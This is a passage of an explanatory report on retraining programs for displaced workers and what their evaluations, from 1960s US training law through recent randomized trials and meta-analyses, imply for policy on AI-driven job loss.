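# What evaluations of displaced-worker retraining programs imply for AI-driven job loss

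## What retraining programs are and how their effects are measured

Retraining means teaching people who have worked in one occupation the skills for another. Governments have paid for it on a large scale since the 1960s, mostly through classroom courses and partly through subsidies to employers who train new hires on the job. Calls for retraining return whenever imports, recessions or new machines put people out of work, and they have returned with AI. *Reviewing the evidence on worker retraining programs*, from the AI developer Anthropic, calls retraining the most popular policy option for easing the disruption that AI may bring to the labor market. It introduces a study by the independent researcher David Roodman and Anthropic's economist Maxim Massenkoff.

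Economists have studied retraining extensively. Roodman and Massenkoff drew on 56 randomized studies from the United States alone, and there are also many non-randomized studies. But most of the American trials enrolled people quite unlike an office worker with twenty years in the same job, and some studies make more reliable comparisons than others.

### Who counts as a displaced worker

A displaced worker is someone who lost a steady job because the employer closed, cut staff or abolished the position. This excludes people who were fired for cause or quit for something better. American law uses the term "dislocated worker" for roughly the same group.

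The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) gives the official count of displaced workers, based on a household survey conducted every second January. From 2023 through 2025, 7.4 million people aged 20 or over lost jobs because their plant or company closed or moved, there was too little work, or their employer abolished their position or shift. Of these, 3.3 million had been with the employer for at least three years, a reasonable cutoff for calling a worker settled. About a third of this long-tenured group were 55 or older, and 44.4 percent lost their jobs because the employer abolished their position or shift. Jobs lost because a firm handed a department's work to software would most likely be counted among the abolished positions, but the survey doesn't distinguish them from jobs lost in other reorganizations. It also leaves out the self-employed, so it would not count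 a freelance translator whose clients switched to a chatbot.

Federal programs separate low-income jobseekers from displaced workers, as Jacobs (2025) describes in *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining*. The "adult" stream largely serves people with little work history, low earnings and sometimes weak basic skills, while the "dislocated worker" stream serves somewhat older people who lost stable jobs. Most American training trials enrolled people like those in the adult stream. According to the workforce newsletter Work Shift, the programs in Roodman and Massenkoff's review mostly prepared low-income and young jobseekers for jobs such as nursing aide, IT support technician and welder.

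The same training result can mean different things for different workers. A trainee might be a 26-year-old who earns $14,000 a year from part-time shifts, or a 52-year-old insurance adjuster who earned $70,000 until her employer closed the office. Nursing assistant is among the most common jobs for federally funded trainees, and Jacobs's *AI & the Retraining Challenge* puts its annual salary below $25,000. That could still be a large raise for the part-time worker, but it would leave the adjuster earning over $45,000 a year less than before. A successful trial of the course on people like the part-time worker doesn't show how to recover that loss. The adjuster also gives up more by attending class, because an employer might pay for her experience now.

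Automation may also affect young people by keeping them from being hired. Kremen's *MDTA*, a 1974 history written for the Department of Labor, cites Walter Buckingham, director of a school of industrial management, who argued in the debates of that period that automation rarely results in firing. He said of the displaced worker, "He is the one who is not hired." The same concern now applies to workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations with high AI exposure, where AI could do or speed up a large share of the tasks. Exposure is not a forecast of job loss. Work Shift reported in 2026 that employment in this group was 19 percent lower than it would have been had it kept pace with employment among people of the same age in less exposed jobs. The Stanford researchers who produced the figure could not establish whether AI caused the gap. Young people who are never hired have no previous wage to recover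 and do not appear in displacement statistics, and "retraining" does not accurately describe help in getting a first job.

### From the 1962 Act to today's programs

American training policy began as a response to automation. The Department of Labor's *Eras of the New Frontier and the Great Society 1961-1969* describes a widespread fear, from the 1950s on, that machines would wipe out low-skill jobs and cause mass, permanent unemployment. Congress first tried a program for depressed regions in 1961, but it never trained more than about 12,000 people a year. In March 1962, Congress passed the Manpower Development and Training Act. President Kennedy (1962), in *Statement by the President Upon Signing the Manpower Development and Training Act*, promised training for hundreds of thousands of workers who lacked the skills that a changing economy required. According to the Richmond Fed, a regional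 arm of the US central bank, eligible workers could expect up to 52 weeks of training and then guidance from the public employment service about suitable work.

Politicians disagreed from the start about whom the program was for. Kremen recounts that Senator Joseph Clark's original bill limited retraining to unemployed heads of families who were over 30 and had at least five years in the labor force, which is close to a definition of displaced workers. The Kennedy administration wanted the Secretary of Labor to decide who qualified, partly with unemployed youth in mind. Barnow and Smith (2015) write in *Employment and Training Programs* that the expected job losses from automation did not materialize and that the program soon served mainly economically disadvantaged people. It enrolled about 1.9 million people between 1963 and 1972, two-thirds of them in classrooms. LaLonde (2003) notes in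 *Employment and Training Programs* that federal training policy has continued to target both low-income and displaced workers. But the experience of the 1960s helps explain why so much of the evidence is about low-income people.

Four more laws followed, and Barnow and Smith trace the changes:

- The Comprehensive Employment and Training Act of 1973 handed most decisions to local governments. Temporary public jobs grew into its largest component.
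- The Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 (JTPA) ended the public jobs and gave states and local business councils more say. It kept separate money for poor adults, nearly all of whom had to pass an income test, and for displaced workers, who faced none.
- The Workforce Investment Act of 1998 (WIA) opened basic job-search help to everyone. People who still could not find or keep work could move on to counseling and then to training, for which they received a voucher to spend with an approved provider.
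- The Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act of 2014 (WIOA) retained much of that structure, including the separate streams for adults, displaced workers and youth, and it provides most federal training today.

The current system is small. Jacobs estimates that WIOA's adult and displaced-worker streams reach about 500,000 people a year, of whom roughly 200,000 receive training vouchers, at a cost of about $500 million. Even if every voucher went to a long-tenured displaced worker, fewer than one in five of the people who joined that group in an average year between 2023 and 2025 would get one.

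These programs also provide services other than training. Barnow and Smith cite data from 2002 to 2005 showing that 46.6 percent of adults leaving WIA had received classroom training, with state figures ranging from 14 to 96 percent. An estimate of a program's effect can therefore combine people who spent a year at a community college with people who got an afternoon of résumé help.

Trade Adjustment Assistance is separate from these laws. Congress created it more than 60 years ago for workers who lose jobs to foreign trade, and it combines training with income support, relocation money and help with job search. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) describes it as the closest American precedent for aid to people displaced by AI, though the program did not reach many of the workers it was meant for.

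Sector programs are a newer model, and nonprofit organizations run the best known of them. A sector program trains people for jobs in one industry, designs the course with that industry's employers, screens applicants and helps graduates find jobs. Brookings' *Do sectoral training programs work?* notes that ordinary training usually lacks an explicit link to employers' demand. The trials of sector programs also enrolled mainly disadvantaged people.

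In Europe, retraining usually falls under "active labor market programs," public measures that try to get people into work, such as training, job-search assistance and hiring subsidies, rather than only paying them benefits. Several Western European countries had nationwide retraining schemes when the U.S. Congress was still debating its first one.

### How evaluators tell whether training worked

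The simplest measure is the share of participants who find jobs. Jacobs reports that 70 percent of participants in WIOA's core programs in 2023 had work in the second and fourth quarters after leaving. This rate doesn't measure the programs' effect, because many participants would have found work anyway. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 66.1 percent of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026, whether or not they had been in a program. The two groups differ in many ways, so the gap between their rates doesn't measure the programs' effect either. Program managers can also raise their employment rates by choosing whom to admit. Barnow and Smith describe a concern, persisting since the 1960s, about "cream skimming", or selecting applicants who would do well even without the program's help.

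Comparing a trainee's earnings before and after a course is misleading because people tend to enroll when something has just gone wrong, so the result depends on which earlier year is used. Suppose a machinist earns $48,000 a year until his plant closes in May, leaving him with $20,000 for that year. He enrolls the following January, and two years after finishing he earns $36,000. That is $16,000 more than he earned in the year before he enrolled, but $12,000 less than in his last full year at the plant. A colleague with the same history who skipped the course and kept looking for work now earns $35,000. If the two men really are alike, the training added $1,000.

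Economists call the fall in earnings before enrollment "Ashenfelter's dip", after Orley Ashenfelter, whose 1978 paper on training and earnings is the classic reference. The dip still makes program effects hard to measure. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) analyzes more than 23 million WIOA participation records from 2017 to 2023. Most of the successes in those records were wage gains, which, according to the paper's abstract, may reflect a "catch-up" toward normal pay that would have happened without the program.

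Random assignment addresses this problem. When a program has more applicants than places, or when a government agrees to run an experiment, a lottery decides who gets an offer. The two groups are then similar on average in everything that came before, including the depth of the earnings dip and traits, such as persistence, that datasets don't record. Any later difference between them beyond what chance would produce comes from the offer. The national trial of JTPA, which ran from 1987 to 1992, assigned more than 20,000 people this way.

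People do not always follow their lottery assignment, so there are two measures of success, which readers easily confuse. Suppose an agency has 2,000 applicants and offers training to 1,000 of them by lot. Of those offered training, 600 train, and the rest find a job first, move away or lose interest. In the control group, 200 train anyway, perhaps because a nearby college runs a similar course. Later, people in the offered group earn on average $800 a year more than people in the control group.

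That $800 is the effect of the offer, known as the "intention-to-treat" effect. It covers all 1,000 people with an offer and all 1,000 without, whether or not they trained. Comparing the 600 people who took up the offer with the 400 who did not would bring back the bias that the lottery removed, because the 400 include people who dropped out because they had already found a good job.

To learn what training did for the people who took it, evaluators divide by the change in participation that the offer caused:

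effect of taking part = $800 / (0.60 − 0.20) = $800 / 0.40 = $2,000 a year

The offered group earned $800,000 more in total, and the offer put an additional 400 people into training. If the offer raised earnings only by getting those 400 people into training, they account for the whole amount, or $2,000 each. Howard Bloom published the basic idea in 1984 in a paper on no-shows in experiments.

The $2,000 estimate is accurate only if the offer raised earnings solely through the course. If people with an offer also met a counselor who found jobs for some who never trained, the $2,000 includes the counselor's effect. The estimate also describes only people whose decision the offer changed, and it may not hold for the 200 who would have found a course on their own. Dividing the effect of the offer to get the effect of taking part also scales up the margin of error, from $600 to $1,500. An agency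 should compare the $800 with its spending per offer, or the $2,000 with its spending per additional trainee. Comparing the $2,000 with spending per offer would make the benefit look two and a half times as large as it is. Anthropic states the averages from Roodman and Massenkoff's review per person offered a training slot.

Trials are expensive and rare, so much of the evidence comes from quasi-experiments, which use some near-random feature of the real world in place of a lottery. For example, two laid-off workers with similar files may be assigned to different officials, one of whom approves far more applications. Comparing everyone assigned to the lenient official with everyone assigned to the strict one comes close to comparing lottery winners and losers. Cutoffs can also create comparable groups. If a program admits people who score 60 on a test and rejects those who score 59, the two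 groups are nearly the same. Barnow and Smith urge governments to build such cutoffs into programs from the start, as education policy has done.

Matching is weaker and far more common. The evaluator compares each trainee with one or more people who did not train but have the same age, schooling, region, past industry and past earnings. Leung and Pei's *Further Education During Unemployment* (2023) applies this approach to unemployed people who enrolled in college. Some writers, including Jacobs, count matching as a quasi-experiment, but nothing in it resembles random assignment. It works only if the evaluator has measured everything that affects both the decision to train and later earnings. Otherwise, the estimate can be biased in either direction. Ambitious people may be more likely to enroll, which makes training look more effective than it is. People who know that no local employer will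 hire them in their old trade may also be more likely to enroll, which makes training look useless or harmful. Even workers with identical earnings histories may differ, since the same dip in earnings can come from a temporary layoff for one and the end of an occupation for another. A study that matches on several years of detailed earnings deserves more trust than one that matches on age and education, and both deserve less than a sound trial on the same kind of worker.

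When an evaluation measures earnings matters as much as its choice of comparison. Lock-in is the earnings and job offers a trainee loses by being in class instead of working or searching. According to Work Shift, the programs in Roodman and Massenkoff's review last six months on average and cost about $13,000 per participant. If a displaced worker could have found a $3,000-a-month job after two months of looking, six months in a classroom costs her at least $12,000 in pay, not counting the cost of the course. If the training raises her earnings by $2,000 a year, she needs six years of work to make up the lost pay. An evaluation that stopped after eighteen months would end when she had made up little of it.

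Long studies run into the opposite problem, fade-out, in which a program's effect shrinks over the years. This can happen even if trainees' earnings don't fall, because the control group may catch up as people without the course work their way into similar jobs. The skill may also lose value because employers stop needing it. The gap between the groups doesn't reveal which of these happened, but the difference matters for AI-driven job loss. If the control group catches up, that shows workers can recover without training, while a skill that loses its value may leave everyone who relied on it worse off.

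### The argument for retraining, step by step

People who recommend retraining as the answer to AI job loss seldom spell out what must be true for it to work. The argument needs at least these seven premises:

1. The loss is of a size that training can repair. A course that adds $2,000 a year does a lot for someone whose pay has dropped by $3,000 and little for someone whose pay has dropped by $20,000.

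2. Training raises displaced workers' earnings. Trials on low-income jobseekers cannot settle this, and Jacobs found scant evidence on workers displaced by automation in particular.

3. The best programs can be expanded. An average course may be too weak, in which case the argument leans on a few unusually good ones. They would have to keep their results with new staff, in new cities and with applicants whom they would once have turned away.

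4. Trainees' gains are not other jobseekers' losses. Crowding out occurs when a trainee gets a job that another jobseeker would otherwise have got. An ordinary trial counts that job as a success for the program even though no more people are working than before.

5. New skills last long enough to repay the cost. One way to express this is the skill half-life, the time in which the extra pay from a newly learned skill falls by half. With a half-life of five years, a gain of $2,000 a year shrinks to $1,000 after five years and $500 after ten.

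6. There are jobs to move into. Training can qualify someone for a vacancy but does not create one, and the new occupation should not be next in line for automation. If this premise fails, the others hardly matter.

7. No other use of the money does more. Help with job search costs much less than a course. Wage insurance, a temporary payment that covers part of the gap between a displaced worker's old wage and a lower new one, requires no time in class at all. Training could pass every earlier test and still be the wrong thing to buy first.

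## How much displaced workers lose

Whether training can make up for the loss from displacement depends first on how large the loss is. The right measure is the gap between what displaced workers earn and what they would have earned had they kept their jobs. Economists can't observe the second figure, so they estimate it from the earnings of similar workers who stayed employed. Their estimates of the loss depend partly on which workers they count as similar.

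### Estimates from Pennsylvania, the United States and Europe

Much later research builds on *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1992), which follows 5 percent of Pennsylvania's wage and salary workers through unemployment-insurance records from 1974 to 1986. The sample was limited to people born between 1930 and 1959 who had worked for the same firm since at least 1974. Of these, 9,568 left their firms between 1980 and 1986 and 14,028 stayed. The records did not include reasons for leaving, so the economists counted a departure as part of a mass layoff if the firm's workforce soon afterwards was more than 30 percent below its late-1970s peak.

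Six years after a mass layoff, displaced workers were earning about $1,500 a quarter less than expected, a loss equal to 25 percent of their old pay. The gap hardly narrowed after the third year. Their earnings had begun to slip about three years before the job ended and were roughly $1,000 a quarter below expectations by the end. This early dip, which makes training look more effective than it is, also makes job loss look less severe, because using only the last year at the firm as the baseline would have made the estimated loss nearly 50 percent smaller.

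The national figures are lower. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter 2011) used Social Security records to track men aged 50 or under who had worked at least three years for a firm with 50 or more employees and left when it shrank by at least 30 percent. For men who lost their jobs in a recession, the earnings shortfall was 39 percent in the first year and still 15 to 20 percent ten to twenty years later. For those who lost their jobs in an expansion, it was 25 percent in the first year and about 10 percent ten to twenty years later.

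Davis and von Wachter also added up 20 years of lost earnings, discounted by 5 percent a year, so that a dollar lost ten years after the layoff counts as about 61 cents. The total averaged 1.4 years of pre-layoff pay for layoffs when unemployment was below 6 percent, and 2.8 years when it was above 8 percent. For a man earning $60,000, those losses would be $84,000 and $168,000. If AI displaced enough people at once to push up unemployment, each of them would probably lose more, although the estimates come from ordinary business cycles and may be a poor guide to a long technological shift.

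Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues (2022), in *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss Across Countries*, used the same method on administrative records from seven European countries. They matched each displaced worker with someone of the same sex, in the same industry and year, with similar earnings, age, tenure and firm size, who had not lost a job in a mass layoff that year. The table gives their estimates for the fifth year after the job loss.

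| Country | Fall in yearly earnings | Extra share of people with no earnings that year | Fall in daily pay among those working | Part of the pay fall due to a lower-paying employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 12% | 4 points | 4% | 44% |
| Sweden | 11% | 4 points | 8% | 51% |
| France | 12% | 6 points | 7% | 68% |
| Austria | 22% | 9 points | 12% | 57% |
| Portugal | 24% | 17 points | 5% | all |
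| Italy | 28% | 18 points | 7% | 49% |
| Spain | 33% | 16 points | 17% | 35% |

The estimated loss depends a good deal on the comparison group. In the Pennsylvania study, everyone in that group stayed with the same employer through 1986, which is unusually steady employment. Bertheau and colleagues found that imposing a similar condition on their own data could double the estimated loss. In the American data, adding people who quit or left healthier firms to the comparison group cuts the loss by about a quarter, though Davis and von Wachter judge the higher figure to be closer to the truth. The Pennsylvania sample is also biased toward smaller losses, because it leaves out anyone who went a full calendar year without earnings in the state. A lasting loss of 10 to 25 percent seems a fair range for a long-tenured American worker, with the higher end more likely after a recession.

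### Where the loss comes from

The southern European losses come largely from people who did not return to work. Between 15 and 25 percent of the workers displaced in Spain, Italy and Portugal in 2010 had not returned five years later. In Portugal, the people who did return earned only about 5 percent less per day.

Long-tenured American workers lose much less from time out of work than from lower pay afterwards. *Policies to Reduce High-Tenured Displaced Workers' Earnings Losses Through Retraining* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 2011), a Hamilton Project paper from Brookings, gives the example of a 40-year-old who earned $48,000 a year, spends a year unemployed, and then earns $12,000 a year less until she retires. Unemployment insurance replaces 47 percent of her pay for six months, so the year out of work costs her about $37,000. The lower pay afterwards costs her $228,000. The paper's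 rule of thumb is that 15 percent of the total loss comes before re-employment and 85 percent after. A full-time course usually increases the loss before re-employment, because trainees tend to delay returning to work while enrolled (lock-in), so it is worthwhile only if it reduces the later loss by more.

Part of that second loss is skill that only one employer valued. *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?*, a 2005 Chicago Fed article by Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, describes workers who know a firm's processes, products and people, knowledge that is worth little anywhere else. Many firms also fill their better jobs from within, so someone who had been promoted at one company may have to start near the bottom at the next. Losses grow with tenure, which fits this explanation. Among Washington State workers who claimed unemployment insurance in 1991, those who had held their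 old jobs for one and a half to three years were earning about 10 percent less four years later than before. The gap was 23 percent for those with three to six years and about 30 percent for those with more. Training can't teach a new employer's habits in advance or restore seniority, so it can only add some other skill that is worth as much.

Losses also vary by type of work. The Chicago Fed article cites survey research in which white-collar workers lost about half as much as blue-collar workers. In Pennsylvania, people who had left finance and service firms were still losing $2,530 a year after five years, compared with $11,200 for people from primary metals. AI-driven losses might therefore be smaller than those from steel mill closures, if displaced office workers can still find office work.

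Some firms pay more than others for the same kind of worker, so displaced workers can also lose pay by moving to a lower-paying firm. Bertheau and colleagues estimated each firm's pay premium by following people who changed employers, then measured how far the premium fell when displaced workers moved. This explained at least a third of the fall in daily pay in every country, as the last column of the table shows. It may matter less in the United States, because they cite research on Washington State in the Great Recession that found no particularly large loss of this kind. Where it does matter, a course helps with this loss only if it gets the graduate hired by a firm that pays well, which a certificate doesn't guarantee.

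Training has the most to offer people who cannot return to their old line of work. In the Pennsylvania study, manufacturing workers who found another job in manufacturing still had earnings losses of 18 to 20 percent after six years, while those who left the sector had losses of 38 percent. Similarly, Christopher Huckfeldt's *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions* finds that displaced workers' hours recover quickly, but their earnings recover very differently depending on whether they change occupation. Bana (2019), in *Identifying Vulnerable Displaced Workers*, found lower earnings and longer joblessness among people whose old occupation was shrinking in their state.

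These comparisons may exaggerate the effect of changing occupation, since people who find work in their old field may differ from people who can't. In the Pennsylvania figures, even manufacturing workers who stayed in the sector lost nearly a fifth of their earnings. If the whole gap between them and the workers who left were due to the change of sector, a course that returned everyone who left to manufacturing would still leave about half of that group's loss.

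### When the old occupation has changed

The closest past parallel to AI is the spread of software through existing jobs. In *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, Braxton and Taska (2023) measured this spread using the skill requirements in nearly all online US job vacancies. They counted an occupation as more exposed to technological change if its vacancies required more computer and software skills in 2017 than in 2007. They then matched the occupations with displaced workers' earnings from the household survey that produces the official count of job losers.

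Workers from the occupations with the fastest growth in software requirements had the largest earnings losses. Braxton and Taska attribute 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. In their account, the old occupation is still hiring, but its new jobs require skills that the displaced worker never had to learn. A bookkeeper who knew her old firm's system well, for example, might find that every vacancy now requires a different one. She moves to an occupation where her existing skills are still good enough, but it pays less. According to their research summary, *Technological change and the consequences of job loss*, the result comes mainly from workers who switch occupations.

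This is the best evidence for the first premise because it identifies a part of the loss that a course could plausibly undo. Braxton and Taska suggest that the best policy for jobless workers may include encouraging them to retrain while unemployed. But the 45 percent is uncertain. The survey relies on people's memories and has no comparison group. Davis and von Wachter note that it tends to show smaller losses than administrative records do, so the 45 percent is a share of a loss that the survey probably understates. Occupations that adopted software quickly may also have differed in other ways that hurt the people leaving them.

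The parallel with AI holds only if AI changes what a job requires and employers keep hiring for it. If firms stop hiring bookkeepers, teaching a displaced bookkeeper the latest tools won't get her back into the occupation, and she is more like the workers in Bana's shrinking occupations.

Growth in an occupation also does not protect everyone already in it. *Technology and Labor Displacement*, by Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, compared the text of patents with descriptions of job tasks to distinguish technology that saves labor from technology that makes workers more productive. Labor-saving technology predicted lower earnings and more job loss for all workers. The other kind raised total employment and pay in an occupation but still predicted losses for older and highly paid workers.

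### What it would take to close the gap

Suppose a worker who earned $60,000 a year loses her job, and her new one permanently pays 20 percent less, a loss of $12,000 a year. A retraining program that cost $3,000 and raised her earnings by $1,000 a year would pay for itself in three years, but she would still earn $11,000 a year less than before. Even a program that reversed all of the loss Braxton and Taska attribute to technological change would recover only $5,400 of the $12,000, if their average applied to her.

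In the Chicago Fed article, Jacobson and colleagues estimated how much schooling it would take to offset a displaced worker's loss. Research on ordinary education suggests that a year of schooling raises earnings by about 10 percent, so offsetting a loss of around 20 percent takes roughly two years. They also gave the example of a worker whose pay falls from $30,000 to $25,000. Schooling returns about 7 percent a year after inflation, so raising his pay by $5,000 takes an investment of $5,000 / 0.07, or a little over $70,000. That could be 20 months of training, with $30,000 in direct costs and $40,000 in forgone pay. They put the investment in a typical public program at about a tenth of that total.

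The same method gives a larger figure for the worker who lost $12,000. Her pay fell 20 percent, from $60,000 to $48,000, so she needs a 25 percent raise to recover. If each year of schooling raises pay by 10 percent, compounded, she would need about 2.3 years of schooling. If she spent even two of those years out of work, she would give up $96,000 in pay. Even if she then regained the full $12,000 a year, she would need eight years to earn that back, before tuition, taxes or interest.

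The Hamilton Project paper similarly estimates that its 40-year-old, who lost 25 percent of a $48,000 salary, would need three academic years of full-time study in high-return courses to make up the loss. That may be optimistic, because elsewhere in the paper Jacobson and colleagues assume that two years of such courses raise earnings by $6,400 a year. At that rate, three years would add about $9,600, or four-fifths of what she lost. The average gain in their study of Washington State's community colleges was far smaller, $1,390 a year against typical losses of $8,500, partly because most people took only a few courses.

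Forgone pay is most of the cost of retraining, which is why they recommend studying while working. In their example, two years of training costs a 40-year-old woman without children $73,632 if she stays out of work throughout. If she takes a full-time job after the first semester and finishes the other three while working, the cost falls to $10,674. Child care would add $20,000 in either case. The cheaper route is realistic only for someone with the stamina and free evenings to study for another two and a half years.

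So the first premise holds for only some displaced workers. Someone with two years in the job and a 10 percent loss could make it up with about a year of good training, but someone with twenty years would need far more than any ordinary program provides.

### Why age matters

An older trainee has fewer years in which to recover the cost of a course. The Chicago Fed article gives the standard formula, in which N is the number of working years left and r is the interest rate:

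net gain = yearly raise × (1 − 1/(1 + r)^N) / r − cost

Suppose a course costs $10,000 and raises earnings by $2,000 a year until retirement, and the interest rate is 2 percent. A 30-year-old with 35 working years ahead gains about $40,000 after costs. A 50-year-old with 15 years left gains $15,700, and would need a raise of $3,900 a year to do as well as the 30-year-old. A 60-year-old who plans to work five more years loses about $600. All three would do worse if the raise faded before they retired.

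Older workers also tend to lose a larger share of their future earnings. Davis and von Wachter put the loss at 8 to 10 percent for men who were 40 or younger when they lost their jobs, 16 percent for men in their forties, and 24 percent for men in their fifties. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), in the journal version of *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, found that age made only a slight difference, but 90 percent of their displaced workers were between 26 and 48, so the sample included few workers in their fifties, the group with the largest losses.

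In the Hamilton Project paper, Jacobson and colleagues acknowledged that many older and less-skilled workers are poorly placed to benefit from retraining, and that wage insurance has the best chance of reducing displaced workers' losses. They proposed more training anyway, partly because they thought it would be easier to get through Congress.

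## What training does on average in randomized trials

The second premise in the case for retraining is that it raises displaced workers' earnings. Randomized trials provide fairly clear evidence of training's effects on low-income and young jobseekers, who make up most of their participants. It is less clear how well those results apply to displaced workers such as laid-off bookkeepers.

### The average across 56 American trials

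The broadest recent summary is *An Evidence Review of Worker Retraining*, which Roodman and Massenkoff wrote for Anthropic in August 2026. Anthropic sells AI models, so it has a commercial interest in how people see AI job loss. It published the finding that existing programs would likely fall short if AI displaced workers at scale, though a finding that retraining works would probably have suited it better.

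Roodman and Massenkoff pooled only randomized trials of stand-alone job-training programs. According to Work Shift, they left out apprenticeships, community colleges and vocational tracks in high schools, and used Anthropic's model Claude Opus to extract each study's traits and results. The pooled average therefore does not apply to community colleges, where Jacobson and colleagues thought laid-off workers should go for long, high-return courses.

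A meta-analysis is a weighted average of results from separate studies, and the weights can change the answer a good deal. Suppose one large trial finds a gain of $500 a year with a standard error (a measure of how much chance could have moved the result) of $250, and a small trial finds $2,000 with a standard error of $1,000. If both trials measured the same true effect, the best estimate weights each result by one over its squared standard error. The large trial then counts 16 times as much, and the average is $588. But a welding course in Texas and a nursing-aide course in Ohio probably have different effects. If true effects typically differ by about $1,000, the large trial should get only about twice the weight of the small one, and the average rises to about $1,020.

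Anthropic's main result is that offering someone a place raised employment by two to three percentage points and earnings by roughly $1,000 a year on average. Work Shift reports about two points and $800. Timing may explain the difference. The Stochastic Parrot's *The Programs That Work Screen Out Four in Five Applicants* (2026), an AI-written article about the review, reports that programs that mainly provide training raised employment by 2.8 points in the second year and by 1.7 points in the third to fifth years. The gain is small either way, but the pool is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

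The earnings gain seems to come from both higher employment and higher pay. If 100 people are offered a place, an average gain of $1,000 a year adds up to $100,000, and a 2.5-point gain in employment means two or three more of them have jobs. Those extra workers would each have to earn $40,000 to account for the whole gain, which is a lot for people who would otherwise have had no job. If they earned $25,000 each, they would account for $62,500, and the rest would have to come from better pay or more hours among people who would have worked anyway.

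### Whether the average program pays for itself

Anthropic puts the cost at about $13,000 and concludes that programs roughly break even overall. If training raises earnings by $1,000 a year, it takes almost 17 years to recover that cost at an interest rate of 3 percent, and nearly 23 years if the gain is $800. The break-even conclusion therefore assumes that the gain lasts for much of a working life, although most trials follow people for only a few years. The Stochastic Parrot puts the discounted lifetime gain from programs that mainly provide training at $14,146, only slightly more than the cost.

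The comparison may slightly understate the return on training, because Work Shift describes the $13,000 as the cost per participant, while the $1,000 is the gain per person offered a place. If 70 percent of those offered a place took it, the cost per offer would be $9,100, and training would break even after about 11 years.

According to Anthropic, the government recovers more than half of its spending through extra tax revenue and lower benefit payments. If the average participant's lifetime gain is about $14,000 and the government gets back at least $6,500, the participant keeps roughly half of the gain. That is plausible for people with low incomes, who lose food assistance and other support as their pay rises. A displaced worker who receives no means-tested benefits would keep more of any raise, so the government would recover less. If taxes took 25 percent of a $14,000 gain, the government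 would get back $3,500, a little over a quarter of the cost.

At national scale the average gain is very small. If each of the 3.3 million long-tenured workers displaced between 2023 and 2025 had received a training offer with the average effect of 2.5 percentage points, about 80,000 more of them would be in work, at a cost of up to $43 billion. About 1.1 million of the 3.3 million had no job in January 2026, though some of those had retired. Roodman and Massenkoff similarly write that effects of this size "would not leave a dent in a persistently high unemployment rate."

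### Other averages, and how much they hide

Earlier reviews reached similar figures from different sets of studies. A meta-analysis of 191 evaluations of employment programs for low-income people found a gain of about $1,000 a year, and an Inter-American Development Bank review of 40 programs found an employment gain of 2.6 percentage points. Such reviews tend to draw on many of the same well-known trials, so their results are not fully independent.

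David Greenberg, Charles Michalopoulos and Philip Robins published the standard older meta-analysis in 2003. They combined 31 evaluations of 15 voluntary government programs for disadvantaged people that ran between 1964 and 1998. Earnings gains were largest for women, modest for men and negligible for youths, and for adults they lasted at least several years. Teaching a trade in a classroom raised earnings, but teaching basic reading and math did not. They found no evidence that expensive programs did better than cheap ones, or that programs had improved over three decades, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to fix retraining with a larger budget.

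The second result may no longer hold, because a few sector programs have since produced gains several times the average. These programs screen applicants heavily, so an average that combines them with ordinary courses doesn't describe either kind very well.

Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026) report in *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins* that fewer than 1 percent of the roughly 5,000 job training programs now operating in the United States have ever had a randomized evaluation. Organizations that agree to a trial are often unusual, and some expect to do well, so untested programs could be worse or better than the average in trials.

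Chetty and colleagues found a way to estimate effects where no trial exists. They linked the records of 105,216 participants to income tax data on American adults from 1999 to 2025. They then used a machine-learning model to predict what each participant would have earned without the program, based on work history, industry, demographics and neighborhood. The estimated effect was the difference between actual and predicted earnings.

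This is a more flexible version of matching, and it has the same basic weakness, because tax records do not measure motivation. Chetty and colleagues expected some bias to remain, so they measured it. They ran the method on 37 samples from 24 programs that already had randomized trial estimates, and compared the two sets of results. The typical error was about as large as that of the trials and 60 percent smaller than that of older statistical methods. They could then attach a realistic margin of error to estimates for programs without a trial.

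Applying the method to more places and years showed that the effects of the same program varied substantially by site and period. So a trial in one city in 2012 is only a rough guide to what the same course will do elsewhere in 2027. The programs with the largest gains placed more of their participants in jobs in the industry they had trained for, and those gains persisted after participants left their first job.

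There are two reasons for caution. Chetty leads Opportunity Capital, which uses these methods to invest in training programs, so he has a stake in their accuracy. Also, the 37 trials cover a mix of sector programs, welfare-to-work schemes and subsidized jobs, and the method may be less accurate for someone whose occupation is disappearing, because people with the same earnings history in other occupations would be a poor guide to that worker's future.

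### The National JTPA Study

The best-known American trial tested the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA), the main federal program of the 1980s and 1990s. The original results were mixed, although a 2025 Brookings essay describes JTPA as often viewed today as a policy failure, and other recent writers say the trial found no effect.

In 1997, Howard Bloom, Larry Orr and colleagues reported results from a randomized trial of training under the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA). The trial ran inside ordinary JTPA programs in 16 local areas, and most of the areas the evaluators approached had refused to take part. Staff first interviewed each applicant and recommended a mix of services, such as classroom training, subsidized on-the-job training or help with job search. A lottery then assigned two-thirds of applicants to the program and barred the rest from it for 18 months. Because the recommendation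 came before the lottery, the evaluators could compare the two groups among people recommended for the same services.

Over the next 30 months, the offer raised adult women's earnings by an average of $1,176, or 9.6 percent, and adult men's by $978, or 5.3 percent. The men's result was less certain. Prices are now about two and a half times their 1990 level, so these gains equal about $1,200 a year for women and $1,000 for men in today's money, close to the average Roodman and Massenkoff found across 56 trials.

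The evaluators detected no gains for young people. Young women earned about $200 more than their control group over the 30 months, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and young men earned several hundred dollars less than theirs. Congress soon cut the youth program's budget by about 80 percent. Bloom and colleagues calculated that the benefits to society exceeded the costs by about $500 for each adult who enrolled but fell well short of them for each youth.

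Only about six in ten adults offered a place enrolled. Dividing the average gain from an offer by that share gives a gain of roughly 15 percent for women who took part and 8 or 9 percent for men. Many people in the control group also found training elsewhere, such as at community colleges, so the trial measured what JTPA added to the help already available in each town. The effect of training compared with no training at all was probably larger, although the trial can't show by how much.

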